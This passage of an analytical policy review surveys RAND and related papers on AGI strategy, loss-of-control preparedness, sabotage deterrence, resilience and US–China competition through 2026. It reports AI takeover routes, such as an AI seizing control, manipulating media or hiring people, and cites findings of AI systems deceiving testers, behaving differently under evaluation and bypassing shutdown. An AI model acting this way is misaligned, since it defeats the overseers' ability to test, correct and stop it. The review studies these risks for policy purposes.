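Vermeer nevertheless opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Vermeer would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research. The argument against a shutdown works better against a permanent ban than against a pause, because a ten-year pause would only delay the benefits by ten years. Since extinction would end them, someone who valued the benefits very highly could favor such a pause if it reduced the risk enough.

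*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a 2025 reply from the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone directly, because it could take control first. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people. An AI that had gained control of humanity could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. It could also manipulate the media so that people didn't resist, or steal money and hire them.

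The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. An AI without soldiers or robots would need some other way to make its threats credible and enforce its orders. The Observatory's main point still holds, however. Vermeer's team tested how hard it would be to kill everyone while people were still free to resist, and extinction would be much easier to cause if they weren't.

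A commenter on the Observatory's article defended RAND, writing that the team had deliberately chosen a narrow scope and that loss of control was a different question. This is a fair defense of the study, but a weaker defense of using it to judge the risk from AI as a whole, which readers of a magazine article with that title are likely to do.

### Preparing for a loss of control

RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined whether governments and developers could detect a loss of control incident, raise the alarm and contain it, a question the extinction study left aside. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under this definition, an emergency can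 begin while people might still be able to stop the system, which is when a plan is most useful.

They found gaps at every stage. Experts disagree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs are best. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Anyone can modify an open model without supervision. Companies' safety frameworks differ on escalation, and there is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response.

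These problems make containment harder. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. Containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices, so a slow argument over whether an incident is serious could delay the response until it is too late to work.

Their recommendations include a shared definition, standard tests, tracking of computing resources and regular drills at AI companies. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to protect whistleblowers. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection seem especially important because a company that has lost control of its model has strong reasons to keep quiet while it tries to fix the problem.

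Others have since worked on some of the gaps. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the term "loss of control" now appears in a California law, a US Senate bill, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some companies' safety policies, but officials still lack a shared understanding of what it means. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. If recovery is impossible, an emergency plan is of little use, so governments have to invest beforehand in limiting the systems that an AI could attack.

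A government can sensibly weigh a very damaging incident against a military setback in its competition with China, since it could recover from either. An irreversible loss of control is harder to compare with such a setback.

RAND researchers have continued to study loss of control. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 US experts about measures against AI catastrophes, including loss of control. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. RAND has also published work on countering a rogue AI. On its planning page, RAND's AGI center leaves open whether any practical safeguard could constrain a superintelligent system.

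### Finding common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (March 2026), Predd and four co-authors try to move the debate beyond its two main camps, one that wants to advance AI quickly and one that sees it as a threat to human existence. They argue that to benefit from AI, people need an "ecosystem" in which they live alongside it and keep meaningful agency, or real power to direct their own future. They also need a global security order stable enough for them to build that ecosystem.

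They call the two conditions interdependent. Coexistence needs stability because governments that expect a war will deploy AI before they understand it, and won't let a rival inspect it. Stability plausibly depends on coexistence too. An agreement between Washington and Beijing isn't worth much if either government can't control its own AI, since the other could never be sure that the AI would respect the agreement.

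According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which translated the paper into Chinese, the strategy centers on agency and "optionality", or keeping future choices open. Predd and colleagues see a shared interest here, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the power to decide its own future, whether to AI or to the other country. That shared interest is real but limited, because a Chinese official might agree with all of this and conclude that the most urgent task is to prevent American dominance.

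The paper rules out some strategies as failures, such as winning the race with an AI that nobody can control or making AI safe in a way that starts a war. But it mostly restates the trade-off. Suppose a US company could spend three more months testing a model while a Chinese competitor catches up. Officials can't decide whether the delay is worth it just from knowing that safety and stability depend on each other.

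They can partly resolve this by preserving optionality, which means avoiding actions they can't undo. They can usually recover from a three-month delay, but perhaps not from releasing an AI that escapes. That favors testing, unless three months could give China a permanent lead. In that case, both choices risk something irreversible, and the decision again depends on first-mover advantage.

In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, another RAND paper, Cibralic (2026) proposes a stricter rule: catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible, and leaders may pursue national advantage only within that limit. Cibralic argues that national leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality, and that these duties should not be balanced directly against each other.

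If leaders applied the rule to the earlier calculation and ruled out any strategy with more than a 5 percent chance of an uncontrolled AGI, they would have to reject racing, at 20 percent, however much the United States stood to gain. They would also have to reject going slower, at 10 percent. They would need another option, perhaps an agreement with China that gave both sides more time. If they couldn't find one, they would be back to weighing risks to choose between the two forbidden strategies. The rule also requires someone to set the limit and estimate the risk, and rival experts would disagree about both.

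Cibralic and Vermeer seem to disagree. Vermeer would accept a small and uncertain risk of extinction for the sake of AI's benefits, while Cibralic puts limiting catastrophic risk ahead of such trade-offs. Both could be right if the risk is low enough to fall within Cibralic's limit, but Vermeer's team doubted that anyone could usefully estimate its probability.

### Criticism from both sides

The Existential Risk Observatory objects to one study, but Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* suggests a broader criticism. They argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to give one country lasting dominance would also be extremely dangerous to the country that built it. If so, planners who treat misalignment as one item in a contest between states misjudge the contest itself, because they count the full benefit of winning and treat the main reason that no country might get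 that benefit as a separate problem.

This criticism fits the favorable futures well, and also the question Mitre and Predd set for their initiative, which was how the US government should respond to AGI. Researchers who start from that question will naturally produce more work about American power than about a danger to everyone.

It fits the later work less well. *Finding Common Ground* treats human agency and international stability as equally important, and Cibralic puts preventing catastrophe first. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that safety and competition are not opposites, because managing AI's risks is a core part of competing well. A country whose AI keeps causing expensive accidents will benefit less from it than a more careful rival. This is a good argument about accidents a country can survive, but it hardly applies to a danger that competition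 increases and that would hurt the careful country just as badly.

Skeptics argue that AI takeover is too speculative to deserve this much attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, a 2025 critique that isn't about RAND, argued that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023. It pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a modest advance that made up answers about 37 percent of the time. Many researchers also doubted that predicting the next word could lead to AGI.

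The evidence of stalled progress is now out of date because of later advances, but skeptics have a better argument that doesn't depend on it. A takeover requires many things to go wrong in sequence, and nobody can test the whole sequence. Officials have limited time, and a vivid story about rogue machines may distract them from fraud, accidents and job losses that are already happening or much more likely. An exercise such as Robot Insurgency could make a takeover seem more likely simply because the players spent two hours imagining it.

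RAND's researchers concede part of this. Pavel and colleagues describe one route to AI control, in which people hand over authority voluntarily, as "highly speculative". Interviewed by Faggella in *Competitive and Cooperative Dynamics of AGI*, Predd called AGI deeply uncertain, but added that progress is outrunning governments' capacity to manage it. Vermeer, who began as a skeptic, argues that the research that reduces the risk of extinction also reduces smaller harms that are more certain to occur. This justifies testing models and securing them against theft, but the case for measures that would help only in a takeover, such as preparing to shut down large parts of the internet, still depends on how likely a takeover is.

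### How AI systems behaved in 2026

Evidence from 2026 offers some support for each side. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But Axios also reported in the same September article that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that people didn't understand.

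Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI systems showed deception and resisted shutdown as reasons to treat loss of control as an urgent policy problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, lists behaviors such as bypassing a shutdown mechanism to finish a task and acting differently to evade an evaluation. It proposes five warning levels, which partly fill the gap that Somani and colleagues found. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicators. At level 1, they appear only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. If the cases that Axios reported happened outside the laboratory, the world had reached at least level 2 by September.

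These findings make it harder to dismiss misaligned behavior as speculation, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. They mainly concern one of Vermeer's four requirements, the ability to deceive people and hide. An AI that avoids a shutdown command for an hour still depends on people to run its power plants and replace its chips.

They also do not show that competition with China caused the behavior. An American company with no foreign rivals could still train a model that deceives its testers, although it might have more time to detect the deception. Slowing the race would therefore help only if developers used the extra time well.

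Better test results wouldn't necessarily show that a model is safe, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test ends. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence of danger than passing is of safety. To judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy in a crisis with China, officials would also need records of how it behaves in ordinary use, most of which belong to the company that wants to sell it.

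## The strategies RAND authors recommend

Officials may have to choose a policy on AGI before anyone knows how well people can control it. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argued that officials probably won't get to decide when they make that choice.

Their evidence comes from three presidencies. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew the United States back. Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Moscow so he could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form the events might take.

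Chorev and Predd want officials to prepare for AI events that could force decisions this decade, perhaps during the current presidential term. They expect some ideas that look infeasible or unnecessary today to seem obvious in hindsight. A crisis changes what is politically possible. Congress passed the Patriot Act just over six weeks after September 11, and the law included powers the Justice Department had wanted for years. Whoever has a plan ready at such a moment has a good chance of seeing it adopted, so the plan's quality matters.

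All three examples are shocks that happened, so they can't show how often governments prepare for a shock that never comes. Being ready also doesn't settle which policy officials should prefer. Chorev and Predd advise humility about that choice and leave it to other papers.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race to AGI endangers the United States, and that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives such a race. In a strategy published in April 2026, they recommend that the US government put avoiding disaster first, whatever course the technology takes, and keep as many long-term options as it can. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it down.

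*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review published two days after the paper, explains the reasoning. A sprint is worthwhile only if all the conditions for a first-mover advantage hold. Frelinger and Mueller add that the United States has to reach AGI first and its own society has to cope with the disruption. A rival's belief in that advantage is dangerous even if it is mistaken.

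#### The Cold War model

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to hit back. American bombers in the early 1950s could not reliably do this because they were concentrated on a few bases. RAND analysts led by Albert Wohlstetter warned that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy many of them on the ground. A vulnerable force gives the enemy a reason to strike first and its owner a reason to launch at the first warning, which may be false.

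Submarines and hardened missile silos weakened both temptations without requiring either superpower to trust the other or give up its weapons. That makes the precedent attractive for a rivalry in which the two governments have little trust in each other and neither wants to stop.

#### A resilient AI ecosystem

The AI equivalent of those bombers is a cluster of data centers, with the power lines, chips, stored models and researchers that keep it working. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller's measures include hardening, dispersal, redundancy and protection for key people.

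In what strategists call deterrence by denial, an attacker holds back because it expects to fail, whether or not it expects punishment. If China could set the American program back a year by destroying three sites, an attack might look worth the risk to a government that feared permanent inferiority. China would have much less to gain if the same attack delayed the program by only three weeks, and it would run nearly the same risk of war.

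#### Fast countermeasures

Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities, because spare data centers don't protect a fleet from, say, a new kind of drone swarm. These capabilities may change quickly and tempt adversaries into aggression.

The faster a military counters a new weapon, the less time the weapon's owner has an advantage. If China learned to track American submarines and the US Navy needed five years to respond, Beijing would have five years to use the advantage or threaten to. If the Navy needed eight months, Beijing would have to risk a war on a capability it had barely practiced with and would soon lose. Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly countered each other's drones within months, so fast responses are possible at least for cheap weapons in wartime, though peacetime procurement is much slower.

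*Analytical Evaluation Report* describes three organizations that would do this work. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would monitor rivals' AI development, identify destabilizing uses and anticipate military threats. The center and a new Strategic AI Response Agency would coordinate through the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon office known for finding new uses for existing weapons. According to the review, two more agencies would be unlikely to make the government faster. New defense bureaucracies often add procurement delays, overlapping missions and disputes over who may see classified material.

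#### What could defeat it

The countermeasures depend on intelligence, and the review finds a contradiction in how Frelinger and Mueller treat it. They doubt that a government could tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they rely on an intelligence center to notice dangerous applications early. These are different tasks, so the position is defensible in some cases. For example, a navy that has learned to track submarines still has to put sensors in the water and train crews, and satellites and spies can see some of that. A cyberweapon, however, may leave no such traces before its first use.

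China might also misread the preparations. During the Cold War, each side worried about the other's missile defenses because a protected country has less to fear from retaliation. Rideout would be less alarming because it would protect an AI program, not a population. But China could no longer stop a well-protected American lead with limited sabotage, and a desperate government might turn to something larger, such as a blockade of Taiwan.

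Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout a relatively low-cost strategy, which the review disputes. Dispersal can make training less efficient, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and engineers who build backups aren't improving models. The claim is easier to accept when the cost is compared with what the industry already spends. If hardening added 3 percent to investment of $400 billion a year, it would cost $12 billion a year. Who would pay is a harder problem, because a company has good reason to protect its models from thieves but little reason to buy spare capacity useful only in a war. Washington would have to fund it or require it.

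Resilience against China also makes a loss of control harder to handle. An operator can always cut the power at its own site, but a system designed to keep running after an enemy destroys several data centers will also keep running after officials shut several down. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted that kind of shutdown. A version of Rideout that addressed this problem would give the owners a tested way to stop everything at once, and would also have to prevent China from using it.

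### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hardening would undercut the best-known rival proposal, which works only if AI projects stay easy to disrupt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines deterrence, competitiveness, and nonproliferation to keep dangerous capabilities and chips from spreading. Under its deterrence policy, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage a rival's project if the rival made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. The threat of sabotage is meant to keep states from making such a bid.

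There is a good case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so a government can object without first settling whether alignment works. MAIM also requires no trust or treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The methods range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centers. A saboteur might spoil months of work just by corrupting data.

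Unlike Rideout, MAIM also offers a way to stop a reckless government that ignores every appeal. It might support a bargain too, since two governments that can wreck each other's projects have a reason to agree on limits. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, governments deliberately put themselves in a position of "mutually assured compute destruction".

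The main RAND reply came in 2025 from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Karl Mueller later co-wrote Rideout, and Michael Mazarr proposed a second alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he also restates the objections:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.
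- Intelligence on a rival's progress won't be reliable enough to justify a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.
- A country that reaches superintelligence before the attack comes could use it to block the attack.
- Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

The danger of misreading seems the most serious, because it accumulates over time. If each government has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to break out, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 33 percent. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but an attack is more likely if a government has promised to respond to a breakout with one.

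The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker than it looks, because a saboteur who only wants to delay the leading project needs to reach only that project. But the saboteur would have to keep attacking, and the victim would learn from each successful attack what to protect. The third objection also fits poorly with Mazarr's own belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually, because a country that gains no dominance from any single step won't become safe from sabotage in a single step either. Gradual progress is still a problem for MAIM, because it gives rivals no clear moment to act.

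Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike would fail. Under MAIM, each side relies on a first strike succeeding.

### Mutual restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr calls the alternative Resilient Equilibrium, and bases it on a view that superintelligence will emerge from many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and probably through several technical approaches. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decisionmaking, may be too complex for intelligence alone to transform quickly. Even where AI makes discoveries, people have to validate them and factories have to make the products. On this view, the most likely threats are a growing series of separate incidents, such as an engineered pathogen or a model that causes harm on its own, and attacking Chinese data centers would prevent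 few of them.

Mazarr proposes four measures:

1. **Restraint and reassurance.** Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. They work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons, and the United States avoids using new capabilities to subjugate others.
2. **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programs, watches for misuse and loss of control, and improves its ability to trace attacks.
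3. **Continued investment.** The country stays close enough to the frontier that it never feels desperate.
4. **Resilience.** This is the most important part. The government protects AI infrastructure from attack, and society prepares to keep working through disruption.

Mazarr concedes that the promise alone would do little. In the simplest of Root's games, each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same, so each would break the promise. Resilience could change that. If sabotage costs money, risks exposure and barely slows a well-protected rival, neither country gains from it, and both have their own reasons to keep the promise. Rideout's hardened data centers would therefore help Mazarr's plan, although Frelinger and Mueller's version doesn't depend on a promise from China.

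Mazarr recommends that the United States be open about its posture but also hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, and these two measures conflict. As a compromise, a government might disclose its total computing power without saying where all of it is. The superpowers did something similar with missile submarines. They concealed where the submarines were, but arms control agreements limited how many launchers the submarines carried, and satellites could count new boats in the shipyards. Disclosing total computing power would reassure a rival only about the amount, however, and a better algorithm could make the same chips far more dangerous.

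Mazarr's plan is most vulnerable if there is one big technical threshold, or if leaders believe there is. He acknowledges that such a threshold could change everything, but reports that neither government currently seems to expect one. Chinese experts tend to see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

### How a late adopter could overtake the first

Jackson describes resilience as a companion to Rideout, for the long contest that begins once someone has advanced AI. The distinction between this contest and the race to develop AI comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argued in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI and should prepare for a marathon to spread AI through its economy. Jackson adds that the competitors will also have to bear the losses from whatever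 goes wrong.

Some accidents will happen however careful people are, and the sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents". In a complicated system, two failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw, and if events move quickly, operators can't isolate the problem before it spreads. AI agents act quickly, and companies are connecting them to systems that are already complicated. One company's mistake can cause widespread damage, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers and cost about $13 billion worldwide.

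#### The model

Jackson imagines four futures in which AI brings large benefits. They differ in the costs:

1. Accidents are small and benefits far exceed costs.
2. Costs are nearly as large as benefits.
3. Costs are slightly larger than benefits.
4. Costs are much larger, though still short of extinction.

For the middle two, Jackson compares a country that wins the sprint with a runner-up that gets the same AI later but keeps its accident costs 5 percent lower. The numbers below are invented to show how the notional curves behave.

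Let *b* be the annual benefit, *c* the winner's annual cost and *T* the runner-up's delay in years. After *t* years, the winner has accumulated (*b* − *c*)*t*, and the runner-up has (*b* − 0.95*c*)(*t* − *T*). When benefits exceed costs, the runner-up moves ahead once:

*t* > *T* × (*b* − 0.95*c*) / 0.05*c*

With annual benefits of 100 and a three-year delay, the results are:

| Winner's annual costs | Winner's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | Runner-up overtakes after |
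|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 63 years |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 18 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | About 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

A 5 percent advantage is decisive only when AI's costs nearly equal its benefits. If AI turns out to be mostly beneficial, the runner-up waits decades. If costs exceed benefits by more than about 5.3 percent, both countries lose money, the runner-up more slowly.

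The last row also assumes that the winner's accidents don't cross the border. If they do, Jackson notes, the runner-up starts in debt. On the other hand, the winner has to repay what it spent on the sprint, and the runner-up can learn from the winner's mistakes. A winner that was losing money on AI could also switch some of it off. Jackson's argument is strongest where switching AI off is difficult, either because the economy depends on it or because other people's systems cause the damage.

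#### Steps at every level

Most of the measures are ordinary precautions. A person who lets an AI agent manage money can keep a second account that the agent can't reach. A company can limit how many orders an agent places per hour, so a mistake produces ten unwanted parts instead of ten thousand. Power companies can keep manual controls, and data center owners can develop ways to stop one customer's AI without shutting down the whole building. Local emergency managers can find out now whether they have the authority to disconnect a data center.

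At the national level, Jackson suggests public education, help for displaced workers, and government support for insurers in case of very large losses, as the United States provided for terrorism losses after 2001. Most of these steps work even when nobody knows who caused an incident, so they are useful in the kind of confusion that Robot Insurgency's players faced.

Companies may still underinvest in protection. A firm that protects itself can suffer anyway if a careless supplier's agent disrupts the network they share, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Manual fallbacks are especially hard to sustain because a company must keep paying people to practice work that its competitors have automated.

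### If self-improving AI outruns everyone else

Rideout, Resilient Equilibrium and Jackson's marathon all assume that the country that is behind will have some time to respond. *Analytical Evaluation Report* considers this assumption the central weakness of Rideout. An AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might design a better version of itself. If the leader's research accelerated this way, the gap could grow every month, and a country that rode out the transition might survive but no longer have any influence.

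Jackson's model can show how this would happen if benefits and costs both grew every year and the runner-up followed the same path three years behind. In the row where the winner's costs are 95, the runner-up would need about seven and a half years to move ahead at 10 percent growth, instead of six. Above about 25 percent, it would never move ahead, even though its costs would still be 5 percent lower. Jackson sets aside futures in which the first mover gains a massive and durable advantage, so this result shows a limit of the argument and doesn't refute it.

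According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller answer that AGI's benefits might "manifest slowly or unevenly" (a phrase Jackson quotes), that organizations may be slow to use them and that fast followers may catch up. These are reasons to think an explosive lead is unlikely, but they offer little help to a government whose rival has one. The review's complaint that the paper underdevelops this case seems fair.

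A stronger defense of Rideout is that it doesn't require the United States to slow down. If explosive progress begins in America, resilience protects the country from attack. If it begins in China, Rideout is in serious trouble, but a strategy of racing would already have failed. Nuclear weapons would still protect the United States from invasion if James Fearon is right that they can keep even a weak state secure, but they wouldn't preserve the country's influence or economy.

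The objection is still a reason for the US government to track how long the second-best developer takes to match the best, and to decide in advance how much growth in that interval would trigger an emergency effort to catch up. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gained most by responding while the gap was small. Without a threshold set in advance, officials could keep riding out the transition after it had stopped being survivable.

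### A preparedness plan for Europe

Europe already has the problems of a follower in the race to AGI. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They find that Europe doesn't follow frontier AI closely enough, trails on key measures of competitiveness and has only limited leverage over the companies and countries that supply AI. One source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

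They propose that the European Commission's president commission an AGI Preparedness Report, ideally finished within six months. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. The lead author should have technical credibility and the highest political standing, work with a small team of leading experts, and be free to reach independent conclusions. The European Council, where national leaders meet, should discuss the result at a dedicated event.

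Negele and colleagues emphasize the lead author's standing because existing European and national strategies are fragmented, and a respected figure might get 27 governments to discuss the same plan. The governments might still not carry it out. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, wrote a much-praised report on European competitiveness in 2024, but governments have been slow to act on it. AGI preparation would probably meet the same resistance over money and national control, and there would be less agreement that the problem is real.

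### Paying to keep options open

*A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND paper from September 2026, proposes a strategy built around preserving options, called Freedom of Action. The goal is to keep the United States able to secure geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with its agency intact (summarized in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*).

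The strategy has four parts. First, the government would invest in AI safety and in ways for people to keep control of their lives. Second, it would learn to monitor frontier AI and computing power at home and abroad, and develop technology to verify agreements. Third, it would overhaul its security agencies. Fourth, it would help citizens and companies prepare for crises. The first two parts closely follow the conditions Predd and colleagues had set out in March, which were coexistence with AI and a stable security order.

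These investments are supposed to leave a president free to choose later among seven very different strategies:

- American dominance
- joint development of safe superintelligence with China and others
- informal preparedness, with voluntary commitments and incident reporting
- a verified global moratorium above set thresholds
- a halt to America's own frontier work, combined with readiness to destroy foreign programs
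- self-sustaining settlements in which some people could survive if everything else failed
- acceleration, trusting markets to produce safety along the way

RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) had already compared strategies in a similar way, drawing lessons from six archetypes. The newer paper bases the choice of strategy on five unknowns: how near the danger is, whether people can coexist with advanced AI, whether governments can restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress another country's program. For instance, the case for a moratorium is stronger if coexistence looks impossible but restraint looks feasible.

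Verification technology is an example of early spending that could be worthwhile. If it takes three years to develop, work has to start in 2026 for it to be ready for a president who wants a moratorium in 2029. Spending $1 billion on it makes sense even with only a 5 percent chance of needing it, if having it would then be worth more than $20 billion.

But some of the options undermine one another. Racing for dominance uses up the time and trust that a moratorium would need, and a long moratorium lets an American lead disappear. A government can keep both options open for a while, but only by committing fully to neither. Cibralic's rule that catastrophic risk limits which strategies are permissible might exclude acceleration from the start.

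Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes that the United States has to spend a lot of money. Clark thinks current policy mostly resembles acceleration, like putting everything into a faster engine and nothing into brakes or seatbelts.

### Who must act, what it costs and which futures it covers

The table below lists only the main drawbacks of each strategy. The last two columns are inferences from how each strategy works, and they use Pavel and colleagues' names for their eight futures.

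| Strategy | Who must act | Main cost | Covers best | Covers poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness (Chorev and Predd) | US officials | Staff time, and plans that may go unused | Any future that gives some warning | A crisis unlike the ones officials planned for |
| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | US government, armed forces and AI companies | Hardening, spare capacity and two new agencies | Cold War 2, Mushroom Cloud Computing | The AGI Coup, or a runaway Chinese lead |
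| Threat of sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | US and Chinese intelligence agencies and armed forces | A standing risk of war by mistake | A visible bid for monopoly, as in the New '90s | The Wild Frontier, where sabotage has too many targets |
| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Both governments, and society broadly | Restraint in using new capabilities, and protection for infrastructure | Cold War 2, Mushroom Cloud Computing, parts of the Wild Frontier | A sudden leap by one country |
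| Resilience as advantage (Jackson) | Individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government | Slower automation, and backups that seem wasteful until needed | The Wild Frontier, and long rivalries with frequent accidents | The AGI Coup, or a lead that compounds quickly |
| AGI Preparedness Report (Negele and colleagues) | The European Commission's president, then national leaders | Six months and a small team, then whatever the report recommends | Futures in which Europe follows and has time to adapt | AGI that arrives before governments agree |
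| Freedom of Action (RAND, summarized by Clark) | US government, with companies and citizens | Heavy spending on options that may never be used | Most of the eight, if the options are ready in time | A fast transition that forces an early choice |

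## How the scenarios' assumptions compare with events through 2026

A government that can't pursue every strategy has to judge which future is approaching. Assumption-based planning does this by monitoring whether the assumptions behind each future still hold. Pavel and colleagues set no thresholds for their eight futures, so the judgments in this table are those of this report's author, based on events up to early December 2026.

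| Assumption | Futures that need it | Judgment | What would change the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI stays expensive, and few actors have it | Six of the eight | Cost: holding. Few owners: failing | A lead that followers can't close within a year |
| Companies and government work closely | The New '90s | Holding, but loosely | Companies ignore their audit deadline or abandon the White House accord |
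| An AI incident leads to restraint | The Corked Bottle | Unclear | Several governments accept a limit after an accident |
| AI gives one side a sudden cyber advantage | The New '90s | Unclear | A state uses an attack that others can't fix in time |
| Rivals consider force over AI | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Failing so far | Chinese leaders link a threat of force to chips or AI |

### The cost of leading and the cost of following

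Leading AI development is still expensive, and staying only a few months behind can be too. In its April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, RAND put the cost of frontier training runs at $100 million to $1 billion, with the computing power they use growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer six months behind the leaders would be using a little under half their computing power, which is still far more than a small company or a criminal group could afford.

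State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites a finding in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. That comparison covers public models, and the leading American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the best public models. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run them.

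Chinese developers may be catching up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of the leaders' stronger models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters cited a US official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

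If the official is right, developers behind the leader need access to its models to keep up. An American lab that built AGI and used it only internally would cut off that access, though someone could still steal the weights. If the other two are right, Chinese developers might keep up anyway. Either way, high costs at the frontier haven't confined nearly equivalent AI to a few developers. The eight futures are about AGI, however, and a lead of a few months might matter much more with AGI than with today's models.

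### A voluntary partnership

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so auditors could start work before the standards are set.

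This is much looser than the close partnership in the New '90s, which lets the US government decide who gets access to AGI. A company that chooses its own auditor may choose a lenient one. RAND describes a similar conflict of interest in AI testing. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on them.

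The accord could still help with a problem that RAND identifies. Only the labs have good data on the best early warning of rapid progress, which is how much AI research AI systems do themselves. Each lab has reasons not to share its data first, since competitors and regulators might use it. The accord could solve this if it required all six companies to report the same kinds of figures. A useful sign in early 2027 will be who sees the auditors' findings. If only the companies do, officials will still lack the independent information that players in RAND's exercises kept asking for.

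### An 11-day pause

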